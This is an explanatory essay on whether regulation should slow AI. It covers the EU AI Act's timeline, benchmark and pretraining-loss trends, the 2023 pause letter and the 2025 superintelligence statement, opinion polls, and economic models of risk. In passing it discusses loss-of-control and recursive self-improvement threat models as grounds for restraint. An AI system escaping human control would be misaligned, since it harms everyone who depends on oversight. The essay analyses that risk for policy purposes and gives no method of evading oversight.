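# Should regulation slow AI? The case for and against, the EU AI Act and German resistance

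## What slowing AI would mean, and how fast AI and European law move

Supporters of slowing artificial intelligence (AI) want governments, or the companies that build it, to hold back the most capable systems. The idea entered mainstream politics in March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Supporters argue that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to control them. Opponents answer that delay has major downsides and would let less careful developers take the lead. The European Union (EU) matters to this dispute because its AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the first broad AI law of any large jurisdiction, and because Germany, the EU's biggest economy, has pressed to loosen it.

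People on both sides tend to confuse whether a slowdown is desirable with whether a given rule would produce one. Someone can want a slowdown and think the AI Act is useless for that purpose, or support the Act and want AI to advance as fast as possible.

### How companies build frontier models

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers train these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text and code, and software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,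 credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs roughly 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second would take about a month to do this. The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. It presumes that such a model carries "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

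Many calls for a slowdown stem from a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do it faster. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes the steps of this loop. More capable models supply more research labour, the added labour raises the total research effort, and that effort yields more capable models. The second step could fail because AI research also needs experiments, which require chips. With a fixed stock of chips, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them. Davidson reports that added labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without hitting this limit. That counts against the strongest version of the objection, but Davidson still thinks a shortage of chips could limit progress later.

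### Four meanings of "slowing AI"

A pause stops all training of models above some level, for a set time or until developers meet a condition. Pacing lets development continue but limits how fast capabilities advance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a form of pacing in November 2026. According to a summary by Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, each company would adopt "common limits" on measured capability and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. If nobody reaches the milestone, this type of pacing becomes a pause.

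Delaying release is a much weaker measure. The developer finishes the model and may run it inside the company (internal use) while customers wait. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks for roughly this kind of law, which would let the government block models that outside testers find too dangerous. Both the public and criminals get the new capability later. Research inside the company need not slow. It might even speed up for a while, since chips that would have served customers are free for experiments, though lost revenue would tend to slow it over time.

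Rules written for other purposes can also slow AI. Complying with privacy, copyright and product safety law, for example, takes developers time and money. The AI Act also has other stated aims, which are to set common rules for the European market and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and no article in it sets how fast AI may develop. Critics who say the Act slows AI are therefore making a claim about its effects, which evidence can confirm or refute.

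What a rule slows depends heavily on where in the life of a model it applies:

| Where the law acts | An example | What it would slow |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Export controls, a cap on new capacity | Almost everything that needs computing power, research and ordinary use alike, though only gradually, because existing chips keep running |
| Training runs | A licence above a compute threshold | The arrival of more capable models |
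| Internal use | Safety checks before a company uses a new model for its own research | Recursive self-improvement |
| Release | Mandatory tests before sale | The spread of new capabilities to the public |
| Use by customers | Rules for AI in hiring or credit | Adoption in those fields, and the frontier only through lost revenue |

Recursive self-improvement happens inside the developer's company. If a law starts to apply only on the day a model is released, the developer has already used that model for weeks or months to help build its successor. For anyone whose main fear is this loop, the first three rows matter much more than release dates.

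### How fast capabilities grow

No single number captures the speed of AI. Two series from the past year come closer than most, and they fail in different ways.

The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of original problems by professional mathematicians. Its hardest part is called Tier 4. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model taking the test may reason at length and run code. It then submits a short program that returns the answer, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

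When the FrontierMath Tier 4 mathematics benchmark appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini and zero for most other leading models. The 5% and 6.3% scores differ by about one problem, since Epoch kept only 48 private problems for scoring. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 private problems then in the set, or 97.6%. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a table of Epoch's results, shows another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at 100% in a run that began on 29 September.

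Most of the rise in Tier 4 scores appears even on a single version of the test. Epoch corrected 12 of the problems and threw out 7 in June 2026, so the start and end of the series come from different versions. But Epoch also ran an older model, GPT-5 Pro from October 2025, on the corrected version, and it scored 19.5%.

The other reason is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see part of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems, with solutions. If that access had inflated the scores, OpenAI's models should do better on the problems the company can see. GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 38% overall, scored 25% on those problems and 55% on the ones Epoch withheld, though the difference is not statistically significant with so few problems. Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% on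 the corrected set.

Every Tier 4 problem has an answer that its author already knows and a computer can check. A high score is therefore not direct evidence that a model can choose a good research question, or do well in fields where checking is slow or a matter of judgement. A model can also reach the right answer in a way the author did not intend. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one problem by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work.

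Epoch has since built a harder test. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes its 68 problems, which are associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and were all unsolved as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, henry reports. That is a small share, but no human had solved any. The jump from 5% to 97.6% on the earlier test shows how quickly AI advanced through one range of difficulty. It doesn't measure the pace of AI progress in general, and the earlier test can't measure further gains now that models score near the maximum.

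Pretraining loss has no such ceiling in sight. It measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training, so a lower loss is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal record of this loss, also called log-perplexity, and gave pacing as a reason for doing so. Small differences in loss go with large differences in what a model can do. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

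METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated how fast the loss was falling in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines, by release date, to the losses of the 13 models in OpenAI's data, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, the fall from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years, and at the new rate just under one.

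The factor of seven is due in large part to how flat the earlier years were. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08, which is more than the slow line covers in three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 barely improved on GPT-4 by this measure, although almost three years separate them. AI did progress in those years, through reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but pretraining loss does not capture these gains. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the clearest example. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The series thus understates progress before 2026 and probably overstates how sharply overall progress sped up afterwards.

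It is also unclear whether the new rate will last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a fairly mundane explanation. It suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and put two years of accumulated research and spare computing power to use within a few months. If so, the fast rate is a one-off catch-up. Nobody can yet rule this out, because the steep line rests on less than a year of data from one company. Even a one-off jump, though, put far more capable models into the world within months, and legislators have to deal with those models whatever the cause.

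### How fast European law moves

Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws and later enforces some of them; its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, each amend the draft, and both must approve the same text. The Council usually decides by a majority of at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany has almost a fifth of that population, so its opposition makes a majority harder to reach.

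| Date | Step in the life of the AI Act | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | GPT-3 is less than a year old, and ChatGPT is 19 months away |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach political agreement | GPT-4 is nine months old |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | OpenAI is a month from releasing o1, its first reasoning model |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | The best Tier 4 score is in the single digits or not far above |
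| August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties begin | Epoch starts the run in which GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% |

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It sorted AI systems by intended purpose, with strict duties for a program that screens job applicants and almost none for a spam filter. A model that can do both and also write software has no single intended purpose, so it did not fit the draft's categories. The Council and Parliament added rules for such models during the negotiations, largely after ChatGPT had made the gap obvious. The rules that apply most directly to frontier AI are therefore newer than the rest of the Act.

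The Act took 64 months to get from proposal to enforcement powers. Nearly all of the rise on Tier 4 came in the last twelve or thirteen of those months, when developers already had duties but the Commission could not yet fine them for a breach. Democratic bargaining accounts for only half of the 64 months, since negotiators had a deal after 32. The other 32 went to legal checks, formal votes and transition periods that the legislators chose so that companies could prepare and the Commission could hire staff and work out the details. (Amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but not the dates in the table.) Legislators who find the gap between AI and the law too wide could shorten the transition periods next time without slowing AI, though companies and the Commission would have less time to prepare.

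## The 2023 call for a six-month pause, and the arguments it raised

Lawmakers could narrow the gap between AI and the law by working faster, or AI companies could narrow it by slowing down. In March 2023 a group of scientists and technologists asked the companies to pause for six months. Until then, even people who feared advanced AI rarely proposed slowing it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an AI Impacts essay from December 2022, Katja Grace complained that when people in AI safety considered whether to slow AI, they tended to answer "of course not" and then avoid the subject. She had no strong view on whether slowing was right, but thought the natural first guess was "probably".

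### The letter and what came of it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, proposed the pause in an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI developers to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If companies could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to independent audit, to ensure that AI systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes.

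The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that existing products and most AI research could carry on. It described the target as models "larger" than GPT-4, but a company can make a model more powerful without making it larger, for example by training it on more text. OpenAI had also published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so no other developer could tell exactly where the line was. A government would have struggled to enforce such a limit. The AI Act's compute threshold has its own faults, but a company can at least calculate whether it has crossed it.

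Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By 5 May, the number had reached 27,565. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The list of prominent names includes three researchers at Google's DeepMind, but nobody who ran OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

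No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* credits the letter with making governments take AI more seriously, while companies went on accelerating and investing. The letter's effect on governments is hard to establish, since ChatGPT had already put AI on their agendas. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Musk founded his own AI company that year. Although nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 within the six months, companies continued the training that the signatories had asked them to stop.

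### From a pause to a prohibition

FLI tried again on 22 October 2025 with a one-sentence statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories were more varied this time. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, alongside Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts more than 50,000 signatories and calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

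| | March 2023 letter | October 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| For how long | At least six months | Until both conditions hold |
| Who would impose it | The companies, or governments if the companies failed | Not stated |
| What would change the next day | Every leading developer would halt its next model | Unclear, because nobody has drawn the line |

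The 2023 letter called for a short pause with a low capability threshold, while the 2025 statement sets a much higher threshold and no fixed end date. The statement's practical effect depends on what counts as developing superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A company could train its next three models and claim each time that the model was not superintelligence. Or a regulator could decide that any company aiming for superintelligence is already developing it, and stop all of that company's AI development.

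The signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell called the statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban". Both readings fit the text, because a conditional prohibition is a ban until someone meets its conditions. The disagreement is therefore about how soon someone could meet them.

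### The case for slowing

Neither text sets out its reasoning step by step, but the argument behind them is roughly this:

1. Developers do not yet know how to make highly capable AI reliably safe, and at the current pace they won't have time to find out.
2. Some of the possible harms are permanent, so society cannot learn from its mistakes afterwards.
3. Competition stops any single developer from taking the extra time.
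4. The people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it.
5. Governments should therefore make all developers slow down until safety has caught up.

Some developers largely accept the first premise. The pacing proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, for instance, makes sense only if safety work might otherwise fall behind. It's less obvious that slowing down would help, because safety researchers learn a lot from studying the most capable models, and a crude stop could halt their work too.

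The second premise separates AI from aviation, where engineers made flying safe partly by investigating crashes. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that humanity could permanently lose control if developers at any stage lack the time to make the next generation of AI safe. He writes that opponents who admit this could happen, and still reject any serious slowdown, are in effect saying that in those cases "our plan is to die".

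That is a powerful reply to anyone who accepts the scenario, but it won't persuade someone who puts the chance of losing control near zero, an objection Carlsmith sets aside at the start. Such a person could still worry about other harms, such as engineered diseases or mass unemployment, but would need a separate argument that slowing AI is the right remedy for those harms.

The argument from consent does not depend on how large the risk is. The 2023 letter states that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Opponents can answer that elected governments already have the power to slow AI and have mostly chosen not to use it. The argument also supports a public decision about speed, not necessarily a slower pace, since voters might choose to go faster.

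### The case against, and the replies

The most obvious drawback of slowing AI is that it delays the benefits. If advanced AI would cure diseases, some people will die during the delay who would otherwise have been saved. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive today and concludes that they would benefit from a slowdown of a few years at most.

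Carlsmith's own estimate is more favorable to delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Even on the very generous assumption that safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would be worth it to people alive today if it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by roughly three quarters of a percentage point. If the aim is the survival of humanity as a whole, a smaller reduction would be enough, since he puts the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster from other causes at about 0.1% a year. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily meet both thresholds, though decades might not.

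Nobody has measured how much a year of safety research reduces the risk, so this is a judgement, though economists have built formal models of the same trade-off. The calculation does show that a high risk justifies waiting only if the risk falls while we wait. For the same reason, Carlsmith warns against very demanding standards for ending a pause, including near-total consensus that AI is safe. The 2025 statement comes close to setting such a standard.

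Politicians worry more about rivals. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. If one country slows and another doesn't, the world gets the dangerous technology anyway, perhaps from a less careful developer or an authoritarian government. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen and says people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit it.

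Carlsmith also thinks people exaggerate the pressure on rivals to race. He compares AI to a stag hunt, in which each hunter does best by cooperating as long as the other does too. People often picture a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In an example with invented numbers, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival races, racing is the better choice, because it lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and you win. If the rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and victory is probably not worth that.

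This only works if both governments believe in the danger. A leader who thinks the risk is 1% will race anyway. So what officials in Washington and Beijing believe about the risk may matter as much as the terms of any agreement.

Even a coalition willing to pause could not hold back everyone else forever. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow research on algorithms, because experiments need chips too, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Carlsmith guesses that control over chips could support an international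 pause of at least a few years, but that sustaining one for decades would be very hard.

Much of the dispute rests on the premise about competition, which both sides use. Within one country, competition is a reason to regulate, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind, while a government can make all companies slow down together. No authority can do this across countries, so international competition becomes a reason not to regulate. Someone can accept that AI is dangerous, that the harm could be permanent and that the public never agreed to it, and still reject a national slowdown because rival countries would carry on.

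Another objection is that AI capabilities would jump suddenly when a pause ended. While developers were not training larger models, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better algorithms. People call this stock of unused chips and ideas a compute overhang, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. The danger is that society would face several generations of AI at once, with no time to adapt to each.

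The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. If algorithms kept improving at the rate above, six months would let developers get about 1.7 times as much out of the same chips. Three years would give them about 23 times as much, before counting any new chips. The objection is therefore fairly weak against the 2023 letter and much stronger against an open-ended ban. Something like an overhang may already have happened by accident, if OpenAI's recent jump in pretraining was a one-off catch-up, as the LessWrong post suggests.

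Supporters of slowing can reply that an overhang builds up only if the rules don't restrict chips and research. A cap on new data centres would shrink it. Carlsmith also argues against thinking of slowing as one pause, after which the race resumes as before. He proposes that developers pass a safety check at each new level of capability, which would release the stored-up progress in steps.

Carlsmith's greatest worry about slowing AI is that it could concentrate power. He doesn't think ordinary national regulation has to do this, since the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and manufacturers still compete. Internationally, there is no neutral body that the United States and China would both trust with their technical secrets, so effective restraint might push countries towards a single shared AI project, or towards one dominant power that forces the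 others to comply. Catching secret work on algorithms would also require surveillance that Carlsmith finds "extremely scary".

Unrestrained AI could also concentrate power, in whichever company or government pulls ahead. More time would let countries build checks against that, and even a government that cares nothing about AI safety might join a slowdown to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. The concern that restrictions concentrate power counts most against a decades-long worldwide ban and least against national safety rules.

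All of these drawbacks come from slowing down. Carlsmith's firmest recommendation is the more modest one of building "the brakes", so that governments can slow AI if the evidence of danger gets stronger. *The Closing Window* (2026), a workshop paper on AI governance, examines which developments could make restraint harder later, even for governments that want it. If restraint is getting harder, even someone who opposes slowing AI today has a reason to prepare for slowing it later.

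### What the public and researchers want

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, which bears on the premise about consent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults from late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was developing too quickly.

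Pew Research Center had surveyed 5,119 adults in February. According to its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% said they were not sure, an option the other poll didn't offer. The share who thought AI was too fast was almost the same in both polls, but the other two answers were less popular in Pew's. The extra option may not be the whole explanation, since the surveys were seven months apart, but it looks as if worry about speed is the firmer opinion. In a third poll, by The Economist and YouGov in May, 71% said "too fast", according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

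Support for caution is higher when pollsters offer only two answers. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a December 2025 survey of registered voters in which 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to manage risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a similar split, 77% to 23%, between getting AI right even if that is slower and advancing quickly. People content with the current pace had to pick a side in these polls, and the words "careful" and "right" make the cautious option hard to reject. It is more surprising that mentioning China did so little to weaken support for caution. This fits the September 2026 poll, in which about 8 in 10 rated human control of AI as highly important and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with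 China.

Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) found that 72% of Americans supported "pausing or slowing" AI so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully, and half of those supporters felt strongly. Support was higher, at 78%, among the people who use AI most, so unfamiliarity with the technology does not explain it. But the question included a reason to pause or slow AI, and it combined a complete stop with a mild slowdown, which are very different policies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) distinguished between the two and found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

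FLI published its own US poll with the 2025 statement. In it, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because the other 95% includes anyone who had no opinion or who wants both some regulation and fast development.

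Germans seem to lean the same way. The headline of epd's *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), a news agency report from September, refers to a large majority for a "pause", but the text says that people supported a slowdown ("Verlangsamung"). In Rhein-Zeitung's *Umfrage* (2026), almost 90% called worldwide rules for the use of AI important or very important. Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reports that 92% want an off switch for all AI systems and nearly half fear that AI could wipe out humanity, yet a majority sees AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. Bitkom is the trade association of Germany's digital industry, so it might be expected to report optimism about AI more readily than fear.

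Neither worldwide rules nor an off switch would necessarily slow AI, so these answers show a wish for control more than a preference about speed. People can also have mixed views of AI. In Bitkom's *KI macht Spaß* (2026), a survey of 1,003 people aged 16 and over, 77% of AI users said they enjoyed using it, yet 32% of users would rather live in a world without it, as would 42% of the whole population.

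Caution about AI extends beyond Germany. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults in 32 countries in March and April and found Europeans and North Americans much more reserved about AI than people in South America and the Asia-Pacific region. A worldwide slowdown would need support in countries where people see AI mainly as a route to growth.

There is less good evidence about what experts think. Signature lists show how many people agree with a demand, but not how many would refuse to sign. The largest proper survey is now three years old. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. However, they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

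## Economic models of how fast to develop a dangerous technology

Economists and philosophers have worked out more detailed versions of Carlsmith's arithmetic on a year's delay. In most of their models, someone chooses how much of a dangerous technology to use, or when. The modeller has to guess the risk of catastrophe, so the models are useful mainly for finding out which guesses the answer depends on.

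### How much danger is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g per year, and each year carries a probability d of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−dT).

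Jones also needs a value for v, the worth of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. A typical American figure for the value of life is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6.

In the simplest version, welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, which means that each doubling of income adds the same amount however rich people already are. If death counts as zero, the welfare of survivors after T years is v + gT, and expected welfare is

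W = e^(−dT) × (v + gT)

Another year of AI adds g to the survivors' welfare, but with probability d it destroys everything they have, which is v + gT. It pays to continue until gain and loss are equal, at g = d(v + gT). Solving for T gives

T = 1/d − v/g

With growth of 10% a year and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, T is 100 − 60 = 40 years. People end up 55 times richer if they survive, but the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With a yearly risk of 2%, T is 50 − 60 = −10, so the best choice is not to use the AI at all.

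The optimal choice switches from running the AI for decades to never turning it on when the yearly risk reaches g/v, or about 1.7%. Nobody knows the real risk to within a percentage point, and Jones calls the two values "completely made up", so legislators can't rely on the 40-year figure. The 40 years also aren't calendar years, because in this version all the growth and danger arrive at once, and T measures how intensively society uses the AI.

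The formula also implies that safer AI can lead to a higher total chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is only 0.5%, T rises to 140 years and the total chance of extinction rises to 50%, in exchange for incomes more than a million times higher. Few people would take that bet, but the formula favors it because it uses logarithmic utility, under which extra money still matters to people who already have thousands of times more than anyone today.

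### Risk aversion and longer lives

Relative risk aversion measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. It equals 1 for logarithmic utility. At 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit, however much people consume. For a yearly risk of 1%, Jones finds that moving from 1 to 2 cuts the best period for using AI from 40 years to 4.5, and the accepted chance of extinction from 33% to 4%. At 3, the figures are 2.4 years and 2%. Rich people stop using AI early because getting richer would add little to their welfare, while extinction would take away a lot.

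Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find the same divide in a model where extinction risk builds up gradually. When the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1, their planner tolerates very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. But both models use the same family of welfare functions, so their agreement isn't evidence of how risk-averse people really are.

Jones's second version adds growth of 2% a year without AI and treats extinction as a one-off risk when society adopts the technology. It also allows for the possibility that AI halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

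| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk of extinction, but longer lives raise it greatly. The value people get from consumption has a ceiling, but this doesn't limit the value of extra years of life, which are also what extinction takes away. For legislators, this means that promises of growth are a weak reason to gamble with human survival, while promises of medical progress could be a strong one.

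That second reason assumes that all the medical progress comes from the dangerous AI. If narrower and safer systems could deliver most of it, the acceptable risk would fall towards the figures for growth alone. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people think extinction is much worse.

Jones's model offers a choice between using AI and not using it, though Jones notes that waiting may be best if it lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* by adding the option of a pause. After a correction to the code in August 2025, some pauses turned out to be worthwhile. So even if accepting a 29% risk were better than never having AI, it could still be foolish to accept that risk today when a few years' work might reduce it to 5%.

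### What is it worth paying for safety?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP.

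In Jones's baseline, the extinction risk is 1% over the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in about two thirds of the simulations. Jones gives no value to future generations in these calculations.

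In the other third, the best amount was zero. This happens when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. If spending were a fifth as effective as in the baseline, for example, it would not be worth spending anything. Nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk, and it's hard to see how the field could usefully spend a sixth of the economy. Jones gives a good reason to think that society spends too little on AI safety, but doesn't establish how much it should spend.

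The same values allow a rough test of whether a slowdown is worthwhile. Suppose it costs 1% of GDP a year for ten years, or a tenth of one year's output in total. In Jones's baseline, the average person's remaining life is worth about 120 times a year's output per person, after discounting. The slowdown is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.1/120, or about 0.08 percentage points. Carlsmith's threshold for a single year's delay was much higher, at about 0.75 percentage points, because he assumed that delay leads to deaths as well as lost income. Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is about which of these assumptions is realistic.

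### Learning about harm that society can't undo

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that nobody knows at first how dangerous the new technology is, whereas Jones's planner knows how dangerous AI is. In the model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, every sector that uses it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. The paper's example is secondary schools, which might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots hurt learning.

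Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that the technology is harmful. Suppose that probability starts at 50%, and that a harmful technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, the probability falls to 27%, and after twenty, to 12%.

A sector should switch to the new technology once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That loss is the probability of disaster this year, times the probability that the sector can't switch back, times everything it would lose afterwards. Sectors where harm would be mild should therefore switch earlier than dangerous ones, so the best path is gradual. The only reason to wait is that a sector may be unable to switch back. The planner in this model isn't risk-averse and simply maximises expected output minus damage.

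In this model, faster improvement in a technology is often a reason to adopt it later, because damage grows along with capability. If a sector is stuck with a net loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2% a year, the total value of that loss today, discounted at 5%, is 1/(0.05 − 0.02), or about 33. If the loss grows by 4% a year, the total is 100. The benefits of a faster technology also lie further in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small share of them. Faster growth can still speed up adoption in the early years, when it widens the new technology's advantage over the old one.

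This result holds only if the harm, once it appears, is larger than the technology's benefit. In the 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman note that when the harm is smaller, faster growth can justify faster adoption. They also assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. That is plausible for dangers that researchers can find in a laboratory. But if a problem appears only in widespread use, society learns nothing by holding back, and a series of limited trials is the better policy.

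The model gives legislators a stronger case for slowing the use of AI than for slowing its training. Companies adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage, and a different tax for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a ban on using AI in the most dangerous sectors can help until the risk has fallen. Neither measure would prevent an accident inside an AI company before any customer has the system.

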